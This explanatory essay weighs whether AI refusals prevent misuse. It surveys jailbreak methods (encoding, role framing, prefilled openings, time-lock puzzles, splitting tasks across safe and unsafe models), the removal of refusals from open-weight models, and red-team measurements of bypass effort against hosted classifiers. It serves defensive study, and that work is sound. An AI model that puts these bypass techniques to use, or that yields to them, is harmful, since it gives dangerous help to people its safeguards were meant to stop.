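# Can refusals by AI models prevent misuse, given jailbreaks, open-weight models and search engines?

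## What is a refusal, and what would count as preventing misuse?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. Some of what they learn could help a person build a weapon, break into a computer network or defraud strangers, so their developers train them to decline certain requests, a behaviour called refusal. Safeguards are all the measures a provider uses to stop its model from giving harmful help, including refusals, automated filters, monitoring and account bans.

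Critics doubt that refusals prevent much misuse. Users can often get past a refusal with a jailbreak, which is input written or arranged so that the model gives help its safeguards should have blocked. Anyone can download some capable models and remove their refusals. Much of the dangerous information is already on the internet. All three objections are partly true. How much protection refusals still give depends on who is asking, which model they use and what they could have done without it.

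### One request, followed through a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through the provider's service. The provider can monitor what people ask, and can change or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a full chain of safeguards for such a model. OpenAI allows Astra to help vetted users scale up a restricted biological process, but not members of the public.

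The first barrier is the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to respond safely to such requests, including those written as jailbreaks. The model scored 0.998 out of 1 for safety on OpenAI's own test prompts for severe biological misuse, with no other safeguard running.

When the model doesn't refuse, classifiers may still block the exchange. These are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers for harmful content. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple arrangement in which an input classifier rejects harmful requests before they reach the model, and an output classifier checks the request and answer together. OpenAI uses more stages. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biological, chemical or hacking content and passes anything it flags to a slower model, which identifies the kind of threat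 the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, further classifiers track the numerical activity inside Astra as it writes. If this activity suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until another check clears or blocks it. OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses.

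When a classifier blocks a request to one of Anthropic's strongest public models, the request usually goes to a less capable model, which may answer it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

Meanwhile, the provider keeps a record. OpenAI sends accounts that pass a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter refusals, or ban the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company also bans the user's other accounts, tries to detect new ones, and notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, with 42,000 reversed on appeal. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported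 regions, so it doesn't show how many dangerous people were stopped.

None of these layers removes the ability from the model. OpenAI verifies the identity of some security professionals and gives them a less restricted setting called Daybreak Blue. When tested on writing working demonstrations of software attacks, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

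### The same request to a downloaded model

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Of the layers above, only the trained refusal comes with the download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how the others are lost. A developer can publish filters alongside the model, but users can easily leave them off. The developer also can't see users' conversations or ban their accounts. Users can even remove the trained refusal through further training, and people have already published thousands of text models altered in this way.

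The developer of an open-weight model also cannot recall a flawed version once people have downloaded it. When outside testing showed that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

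Still, many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that dedicated hosts know which models they are serving and could help to monitor them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, argues that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But it acknowledges that one such actor can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else.

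### What a safeguard can do to a would-be offender

Judging a safeguard only by whether it ever let a harmful answer through leaves out most of what can happen when a person runs into it.

The safeguard may stop someone because the model declines their request and they drop the idea. This can happen even if the safeguard can be bypassed, as long as bypassing it takes more time or effort than that person is willing to put in.

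A refusal may only delay people who want to misuse a model. Clymer and colleagues base their whole analysis on delay. In it, people will spend only a limited time on a harmful project, and evading safeguards uses up some of that time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes 20 days with a fully helpful model and evading the safeguards adds 30. Someone willing to spend 60 days succeeds a month late, while someone willing to spend only 40 never finishes. Delay also gives the developer time to fix the safeguards. In one simulation with example settings, Clymer and colleagues had all the safeguards defeated at once by a universal jailbreak, which can be reused for any request. The risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, and they allow one month for a fix. They call this a toy model, and the argument fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

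A safeguard may also leave the offender with worse help. Anthropic's switch to a weaker model is meant to do this, and the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the substitute as less able to help a malicious user. Jailbreaks can themselves degrade the answers they unlock, as *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) documented. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the loss shrinks substantially in more capable models and is negligible for one automated attack, so it would be unwise to count on this effect.

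Some people never ask a model for harmful help because they expect to be banned or visited by the police. Others stop probing because it costs money, and Anthropic charges for some refused requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This deterrent effect is probably the hardest to measure, because requests that people decide not to make don't appear in the logs.

Finally, a safeguard can expose an offender, even one whose request the model answered. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert influence operations. OpenAI banned their accounts and shared what it learned with partners where appropriate. Exposure requires a provider who can see the conversation, so people who run an open-weight model privately avoid it, and most of the deterrence is lost.

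A single successful bypass proves that someone can get around a safeguard, but not that the safeguard prevents nothing. That would be true only if everyone who met the safeguard got equally good help anyway, without spending more time or money or taking more risk. Developers openly concede that their safeguards can be bypassed. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and laborious to find. It says it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction", on the hypothesis that a person pursuing a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so one leaked answer matters less than sustained help. This reasoning is plausible for a long laboratory project, but much less so where one good answer is enough.

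A model can refuse nearly every harmful request and still prevent little misuse if the people it turns away get the same help elsewhere.

### Compared with what?

The standard version of this last point comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the danger that already exists from web search, older software or other models. They developed the idea for open-weight releases, but it applies equally to refusals, which can prevent only the harm that the withheld help would have added.

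Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences society already has against it. The analyst then presents evidence of what the models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said this made the studies insufficient on their own to show added risk, but did not make them wrong.

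In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because open image models could produce pictures of a specific person, non-experts could use them, and defences were weak. The judgement about software flaws is now a poor guide to AI in general. OpenAI now rates Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

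How much risk a release appears to add depends heavily on the baseline. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, had it trained to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the new one, so the release was unlikely to advance the frontier much. This argument is reasonable for one release, but if it is repeated, each new model can be only slightly more dangerous than the last, pass the test, and become the baseline for the next. A fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with web search alone, would show the accumulated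 change.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. The August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones.

### A formula for harm averted

The pieces fit into a rough formula. For each type of offender, multiply five numbers, then add up the results:

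**harm averted = Σ N × r × (1 − b) × (1 − s) × h**

N is the number of attempts, or times someone of that type seeks harmful help from the model. The chance of refusal, r, is the chance that the model declines the plain request or a classifier blocks it. Estimates of r vary with the test. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should, well below OpenAI's figure on its own prompts.

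Here b is the chance of bypass, meaning that a refused person still gets the help from the same model, through a jailbreak or a new account. The chance of substitution, s, is the chance that someone who fails to bypass the refusal finds equivalent help from another model or source. For any given level of help, s tends to rise over time because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The marginal risk, h, is the average harm the help would add beyond what the person could do with a search engine. Equivalent help from a rival model counts only toward s, because counting it in h as well would make the formula subtract it twice.

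This example applies the formula to two types of offender, with the same model and safeguards. Every number is invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| | Casual askers | Determined group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance of refusal (r) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of bypass (b) | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Chance of substitution (s) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Added harm per attempt (h) | 1 | 1,000 |
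| Harm at stake (N × h) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Harm averted** | **6,840** | **720** |

The safeguards avert 68% of the harm at stake from the casual askers and 7% from the determined group. A company that cites its refusals and a critic who cites a jailbreak could both be describing this system accurately. Averaging across the groups would hide the difference. Applying the formula to all 10,010 attempts together, with the average bypass and substitution rates, gives about 13,700 units averted instead of the true 7,560, because casual askers make nearly all the attempts but account for only half the harm.

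The formula treats a bypass as all or nothing, though a jailbreak may take weeks or yield a poorer answer. Clymer and colleagues account for the time it takes. In their model the expected damage is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the number of attempts, D the damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of time people are willing to spend. Safeguards shift p(t) toward later times. The simpler formula also leaves out deterrence, because it holds N fixed, and the benefit of exposing an offender who might have tried again. All of these omissions make safeguards look weaker than they are. The formula also leaves out the legitimate users whom safeguards block, which makes safeguards look better than they are.

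Even if the provider in the example made its safeguards impossible for the determined group to bypass, so that b fell from 0.8 to zero, most of the harm would remain. The harm averted would rise fivefold, to 3,600 units of the 10,000. The other 6,400 would remain because the model would still not refuse a tenth of the group's requests, and 60% of the refused attempts would succeed with help from somewhere else.

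## Why can refusals be bypassed, and could any filter be complete?

In the example above, the determined group bypassed 80% of refusals. A developer can try to lower that figure by training the model better or by adding filters such as classifiers. Researchers have found reasons why training leaves gaps, and have proved that some kinds of filter can never be perfect. The proofs rest on assumptions that real systems only partly meet, and none shows that a bypass has to be easy.

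### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that researchers still use as a starting point.

One reason is competing objectives. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. For example, GPT-4 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but answered when the question came with harmless-looking instructions about how to word the reply. Following those instructions made it hard to refuse. One set of such instructions drew harmful answers to 25% of the test requests. When Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions, none of the requests drew harmful answers, so the extra text alone did not explain the effect.

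The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Models learn language from a far wider range of text than their safety training covers, so they can understand kinds of input they weren't trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the input.

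Wei and colleagues then tested their strongest methods on 317 requests that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 both refused when asked plainly. With GPT-4, 96% of the requests succeeded using at least one method, and with Claude, 99% did. Claude had resisted every role-play trick in an earlier round, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other approaches still worked. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

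These rates are for models from early 2023 and don't show how current ones would perform. The explanation has held up better, but the evidence for it is indirect because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how the companies had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two causes as a hypothesis and described the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation, finding that a model can resist several jailbreak methods separately but fail when someone combines them.

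Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. The conflict between aims would remain at any model size because it comes from what the training rewards, and each new ability adds another kind of input for safety training to cover. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### The first few words

Another weakness is that safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their versions from before safety training. When both versions of a model were given the same harmful answers, their predictions of the next word differed greatly for the first few words and much less after that.

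The arithmetic shows why this can look like safety. If x is a harmful request, the chance of a particular harmful answer is

**P(answer | x) = P(opening | x) × P(rest | x, opening)**

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The model then refuses reliably in ordinary use, but if anything leads it past the opening, the second factor is almost what it was before safety training.

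Qi and colleagues showed that a model needs to learn little to appear safe in this way. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 test requests. When they started its replies with the opening words of a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words.

Ordinary training does little to teach the model more than this. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful reply and then refuse halfway through. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never continues with harmful content, so it almost never gets the low score that would discourage this.

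Qi and colleagues tried to correct this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. On the main test set, the success rate of attacks that repeatedly sampled answers under different settings fell from 55% to 11%. The success rate of attacks using automatically generated strings of text fell from 37% to 18%, and the improvement was even larger in tests that supply the start of the answer. The model lost little of its general usefulness.

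Later work has mostly confirmed the finding and tried to explain it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to word-by-word training itself, whichever alignment method a developer uses. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for models that strongly tend to continue a harmful answer once they have begun it. In such models, standard training mainly changes the early words. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety training of current models as shallow.

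Safety training can affect more than the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that changing the order of training suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method, and most of that gain persisted well beyond the opening. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety and measured a change that lasted through both the reasoning and the answer.

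*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, reports that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless text more and more clearly as an answer goes on, even while the model keeps writing. A safeguard that reads this activity can therefore end the answer. OpenAI's classifiers that track Astra's internal activity use the same general idea.

It is hard to know how much the problem affects the best hosted models, because measuring it directly requires the version from before safety training, which developers generally keep private.

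### Could a filter catch everything else?

If training leaves gaps, a filter can check every answer before the user sees it. A filter can perfectly enforce a ban on listed phrases, but users can get around the ban by rephrasing. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter that judges text by its meaning can be perfect.

The first argument concerns answers that contain computer programs. It uses Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. For example, suppose a filter could always determine whether a program would ever delete a user's files. Someone could take any calculation and write a program that performs it and then deletes the files. This program would delete the files only if the calculation finished, so the filter could determine whether any calculation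 would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that, so the filter cannot exist.

The proof assumes programs with unlimited memory and running time. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real computers have neither, so the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines. But they note that detecting malicious software is also hard in practice.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) sets out more exactly when a perfect filter can exist. If a model can produce every possible text, a perfect filter exists only when some procedure can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. If answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle, although there may be no general method for building it. For written instructions, the proof assumes a reader who carries them out exactly, as a computer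 would, with unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't show that recognising instructions for a bomb is undecidable.

Amer and colleagues prove that every filter for an undecidable rule makes infinitely many mistakes, but those mistakes may be extremely rare in ordinary use. For any chosen error rate above zero, some finite list of texts covers so many ordinary answers that the share left out is below that rate. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on that list never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than the chosen rate. However, no single procedure can build such filters for every list.

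Attackers look for a filter's rare mistakes. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss from each use of the model at α × σ × λ or more, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the least harm such an answer does. As an invented example, if one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes 10 million units of harm with each success, the expected loss is at least 5 units per use. A low error rate among ordinary users does not reduce this loss. They recommend that a rule specify the error rate it tolerates, the conditions of use and the kind of attacker, rather than guarantee that a model will never produce something.

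They also identify a case where perfect enforcement is possible. If a monitor sees every action an AI agent takes on a computer and can block it, the monitor can enforce a ban on particular actions, because it only has to recognise the next action, not predict what a whole program will do. This helps when the danger is something the agent does, but not when it is information that a person reads and uses later.

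Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem covers answers of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that a coded text is as forbidden as the original if the user can decode it, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user has. Any innocent-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that must block every possible case has to block either everything or nothing.

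Under this strict standard, even a weather report is suspect, because someone might have a key that turns it into something else. A practical filter would estimate how likely that is, and could refuse requests to write in code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not apply to systems that examine the request and answer together, as many current classifiers do, so it is better read as a warning about filters that examine only the answer.

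In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters with limited computing time. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking one and locks it with the puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't, so it cannot distinguish the request from an ordinary one.

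The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers also assume but have not proved, and that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings while it runs. It also requires a model specially built to find and obey the hidden request. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived. They prove a related result for filters on answers, which holds even for filters slower than the model, but they construct both the model and the definition of harm for that proof. But they point out that a flaw in Ethereum contracts seemed just as artificial until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

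The narrower practical lesson is plausibly that a filter much weaker than its model may miss things the model understands, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' argument about sophistication. OpenAI partly avoids this by reading Astra's internal activity, but a request that its fast classifier misses never gets the slower check.

These theorems are reasons to doubt that the chance of bypass in the formula for harm averted can be exactly zero for every rule and every attacker, but they are compatible with a chance of 1% or 99%. They also don't show how much time, money or skill an attack on a real service would take. Amer and colleagues mention an older result of the same kind, Fred Cohen's proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus. People still find antivirus software useful because it catches many viruses.

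### A forbidden answer in innocent parts

A filter could judge every answer correctly and still fail to keep a secret. Suppose a town runs a treasure hunt, and its chatbot has instructions not to reveal where the prize is. The chatbot refuses to tell a player which tree the prize is under, but the player has a clue that it is under the oldest tree in the park. The player asks which trees grow there and, in a separate conversation, when the town planted each one. Tourists ask the same questions, and neither answer breaks the rule, but the two answers combined with the clue reveal the hiding place.

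Glukhov and colleagues described this problem for language models in 2023. They noted that Isaac Asimov had found a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform an innocent act and together poison someone. The argument requires a user who knows how the parts fit together and learns something new from them. A user without the clue could do nothing with the planting dates. A chatbot will give anyone the letters of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows a forbidden text could arrange them into it, so that person learns nothing new.

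Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much information can escape this way. They had a small model split multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry into parts, put the parts to a larger model behind filters, and use the replies to choose an answer. They scored the information gained as

**leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)**

where p₀ is the small model's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p₁ its confidence afterwards. A rise from 25% to 75%, for instance, scores 0.82 with natural logarithms.

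With Llama-8B as the small model, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.59 on average, compared with 0.28 for an automated jailbreak, and set off the filters less often. With a different small model, however, the difference on chemistry questions could have been due to chance. Choosing the right option in a test also requires much less than making a weapon. The more general result is a proof that any defence which guarantees a limit on leakage must make the model less useful. The treasure-hunt chatbot, for example, could protect the prize by refusing to discuss trees, but then it would be no help to the tourists.

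The parts of a task can go to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but innocent part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker one that often doesn't. In one experiment, the aim was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. When Claude 3 Opus handled only the innocent parts and Llama 2 70B did the rest, they succeeded on 43% of the tasks, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone.

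The strong model's contribution depends on which model it is paired with. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks alone and 31% with Claude's help. The tasks were artificial and GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact figures call for some caution, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. Jones and colleagues also assume that the user can't do the difficult part themselves or wants to automate it.

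Splitting a task can require knowledge that many would-be offenders lack. Someone who can divide a complicated project into the right questions and notice wrong answers already understands much of it. This requirement probably protects more against novices than against experts. But Jones and colleagues also let the weaker model do the splitting. On a set of hacking tasks, the success rate rose from 11% for the best weak model alone to 22% with a strong model's help. It is unclear how far this would extend to long laboratory projects.

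Splitting a task into separate requests lowers r, the chance of refusal in the formula for harm averted, because no single request gives the model a reason to decline. Better resistance to jailbreaks would not change that. A provider could instead look at requests together, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that this can work only if the provider can link the requests to one user.

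### The same words from different people

The tourist and the treasure hunter ask the same question about the trees. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the more serious example of a question about which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. The answer is ordinary knowledge for someone working on vaccines, but it could also be part of a plan to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. In computer security, a defender and an attacker may likewise both want to know whether a flaw in a program is exploitable.

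A model can consider the reason a user gives, such as a research purpose, but an attacker can invent one. A more intelligent filter might notice an implausible story, though it could not tell apart two people who send identical messages with equally believable histories.

Some of the error therefore comes from missing information, and a better filter can't remove it. Imagine 1,000 identical requests, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. A filter that has only the text to go on can pass them all, which helps 10 attackers, or block them all, which turns away 990 defenders. Choosing at random trades one kind of mistake for the other. Now suppose the provider keeps the same filter but can verify 900 of the defenders and none of the attackers. If it answers only verified users, it turns away 90 defenders and helps no attackers.

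OpenAI already acts on this difference by giving verified security professionals a less restricted version of Astra. Wybitul proposes similar verified access to whole categories of knowledge, with stricter checks for more dangerous material. Basic identity checks would cost less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates from Claude usage data that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries.

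The proposal is untested, and it has drawbacks that this percentage does not reflect. It would link people's real identities to sensitive questions, and it could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates. It also would not stop an attacker with genuine or stolen credentials.

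## How much effort does it take to break the safeguards of hosted models?

The impossibility proofs don't establish how much work a real bypass takes, so testers attack hosted models and record the hours or dollars they spend. The effort required has differed by a factor of more than a hundred between models on sale at the same time.

Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, but testers set different thresholds for "universal". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looks for a jailbreak that reliably gets forbidden information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests on a topic.

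### Hours of expert work

AISI's staff pose as attackers, often in partnership with the companies whose models they test. By December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tried, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

Breaking the safeguards had become much harder, though. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the older model in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, and it then complied with 98% of the requests. Breaking the newer model took about 40 times the effort, with more than seven hours of work and a new, complex attack, after which the model complied with 89%. The comparison shows that a large improvement is possible, but with only one model on each side, it is weaker evidence of how fast the whole industry is improving.

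AISI made similar comparisons between providers, topics and kinds of access. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same testing, gives approximate times for the first three rows of this table, and AISI's report gives those for the last:

| What differs | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Provider | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
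| Topic, with the same model | 10 minutes (not biology) | 5 hours (biology) |
| Access | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (hosted) |

The gap between topics exists largely because companies have put more effort into protecting some topics than others. Some have built classifiers that detect only biological misuse, which leaves other topics to the model's own refusals. Biological misuse may also be easier to guard against, since AISI finds that a filter blocks fewer legitimate requests when that type of request has few harmless uses. Even within one topic, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

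Davies thinks this unevenness explains why public reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict each other. A company can truthfully report that a new model resists jailbreaks on biology topics, and within hours people can post offensive text they easily got from the same model.

Davies acknowledges that expert hours are a rough measure. They depend on who is attacking and what they already know, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Seven hours of work is a serious obstacle to someone acting on impulse, but a small part of a months-long weapons project if the group has a suitable expert or can get the attack from someone else.

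AISI found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Its data came from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked AI agents in many different situations. AISI compared each model's resistance to those attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its classifiers don't improve with it.

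AISI and Davies conclude that robustness depends mainly on how much a company invests in building and testing its defences. The competition data alone don't establish this, because they don't measure spending. But AISI has worked with most of the leading companies on their safeguards, and a gradual rise in general ability can't easily explain a 40-fold change within six months. The conclusion also fits what Wei and colleagues argued two years earlier, that larger models and more data would not solve the problem. Davies doesn't expect investment to stop attackers for good either. Over two years of testing, Davies's team found more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved.

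### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of such an investment. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, which Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's developers begin with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the system should allow and forbid. A recipe for mustard is allowed, for example, but a recipe for mustard gas is forbidden. A language model then writes many requests and answers that fit each category. The developers also use a model to translate these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data include disguised requests. They train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second classifier scores an answer while the hosted model is still writing it and can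 stop it partway. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded Claude model answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded on all ten. The bounty showed that strong protection was possible, but the prototype refused so many harmless requests and cost so much to run that few users would accept it.

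A revised version of the classifiers had smaller drawbacks. Of 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the model without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real traffic, which would mean about 3,800 more refusals a day on a service that handles a million daily requests. They also increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

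In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get this version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In about a week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Four of them got past all eight questions, one of them using a universal jailbreak. The system had stopped over 95% of generated attacks, but participants broke it within days, spending an estimated 3,700 hours in total. Generated attacks resemble known methods, while human attackers can look for methods that the training data lack.

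*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The first version judged requests and answers separately, which left it open to attacks that made each look harmless on its own. The new version reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Doing this for every conversation would take a lot of computation, so a lightweight check of the model's internal activity screens all the traffic first and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

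This arrangement uses about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the larger classifier on everything. The system refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, though Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Filtering that adds almost a quarter to the cost of every answer gives a provider a strong reason to guard only its most dangerous models, and a much lower cost weakens that reason whatever the exact level of protection.

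### The same attacks on four models

Each company chooses its own attacks when it tests its models, so the results can't show how one provider compares with another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested FAR.AI's collection of attacks on four companies' leading models in June and July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

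The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are ways of framing a harmful request, 21 are additions such as an invented role for the model, 17 disguise the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker put together another 500 from the same techniques.

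The researchers tested each combination in three stages, separately for each model and topic. The topics were hacking and four types of weapons: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive. To reach the final stage, a combination had to succeed on at least four of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24. The final stage used 72 requests, and a combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them for any one topic. Testing in stages made the study practical, because the researchers could discard weak attacks after a few attempts.

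Before using any jailbreaks, the researchers sent all 360 requests plainly, ten times each. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one request at least once, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. In the formula for harm averted, then, the chance of refusal, r, was high for all four models. What separated them was the chance of bypass, b:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
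|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5 and about 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 77% and 46% of the expert's. The expert didn't design the attacks for any particular model or topic, so a specialist with one target might do better. The expert's attacks mostly did well on the same models and topics as the random ones, which suggests that experience helps an attacker exploit known weaknesses more efficiently, even without discovering new kinds.

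No combination of these techniques produced a universal jailbreak on the two stronger models or on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

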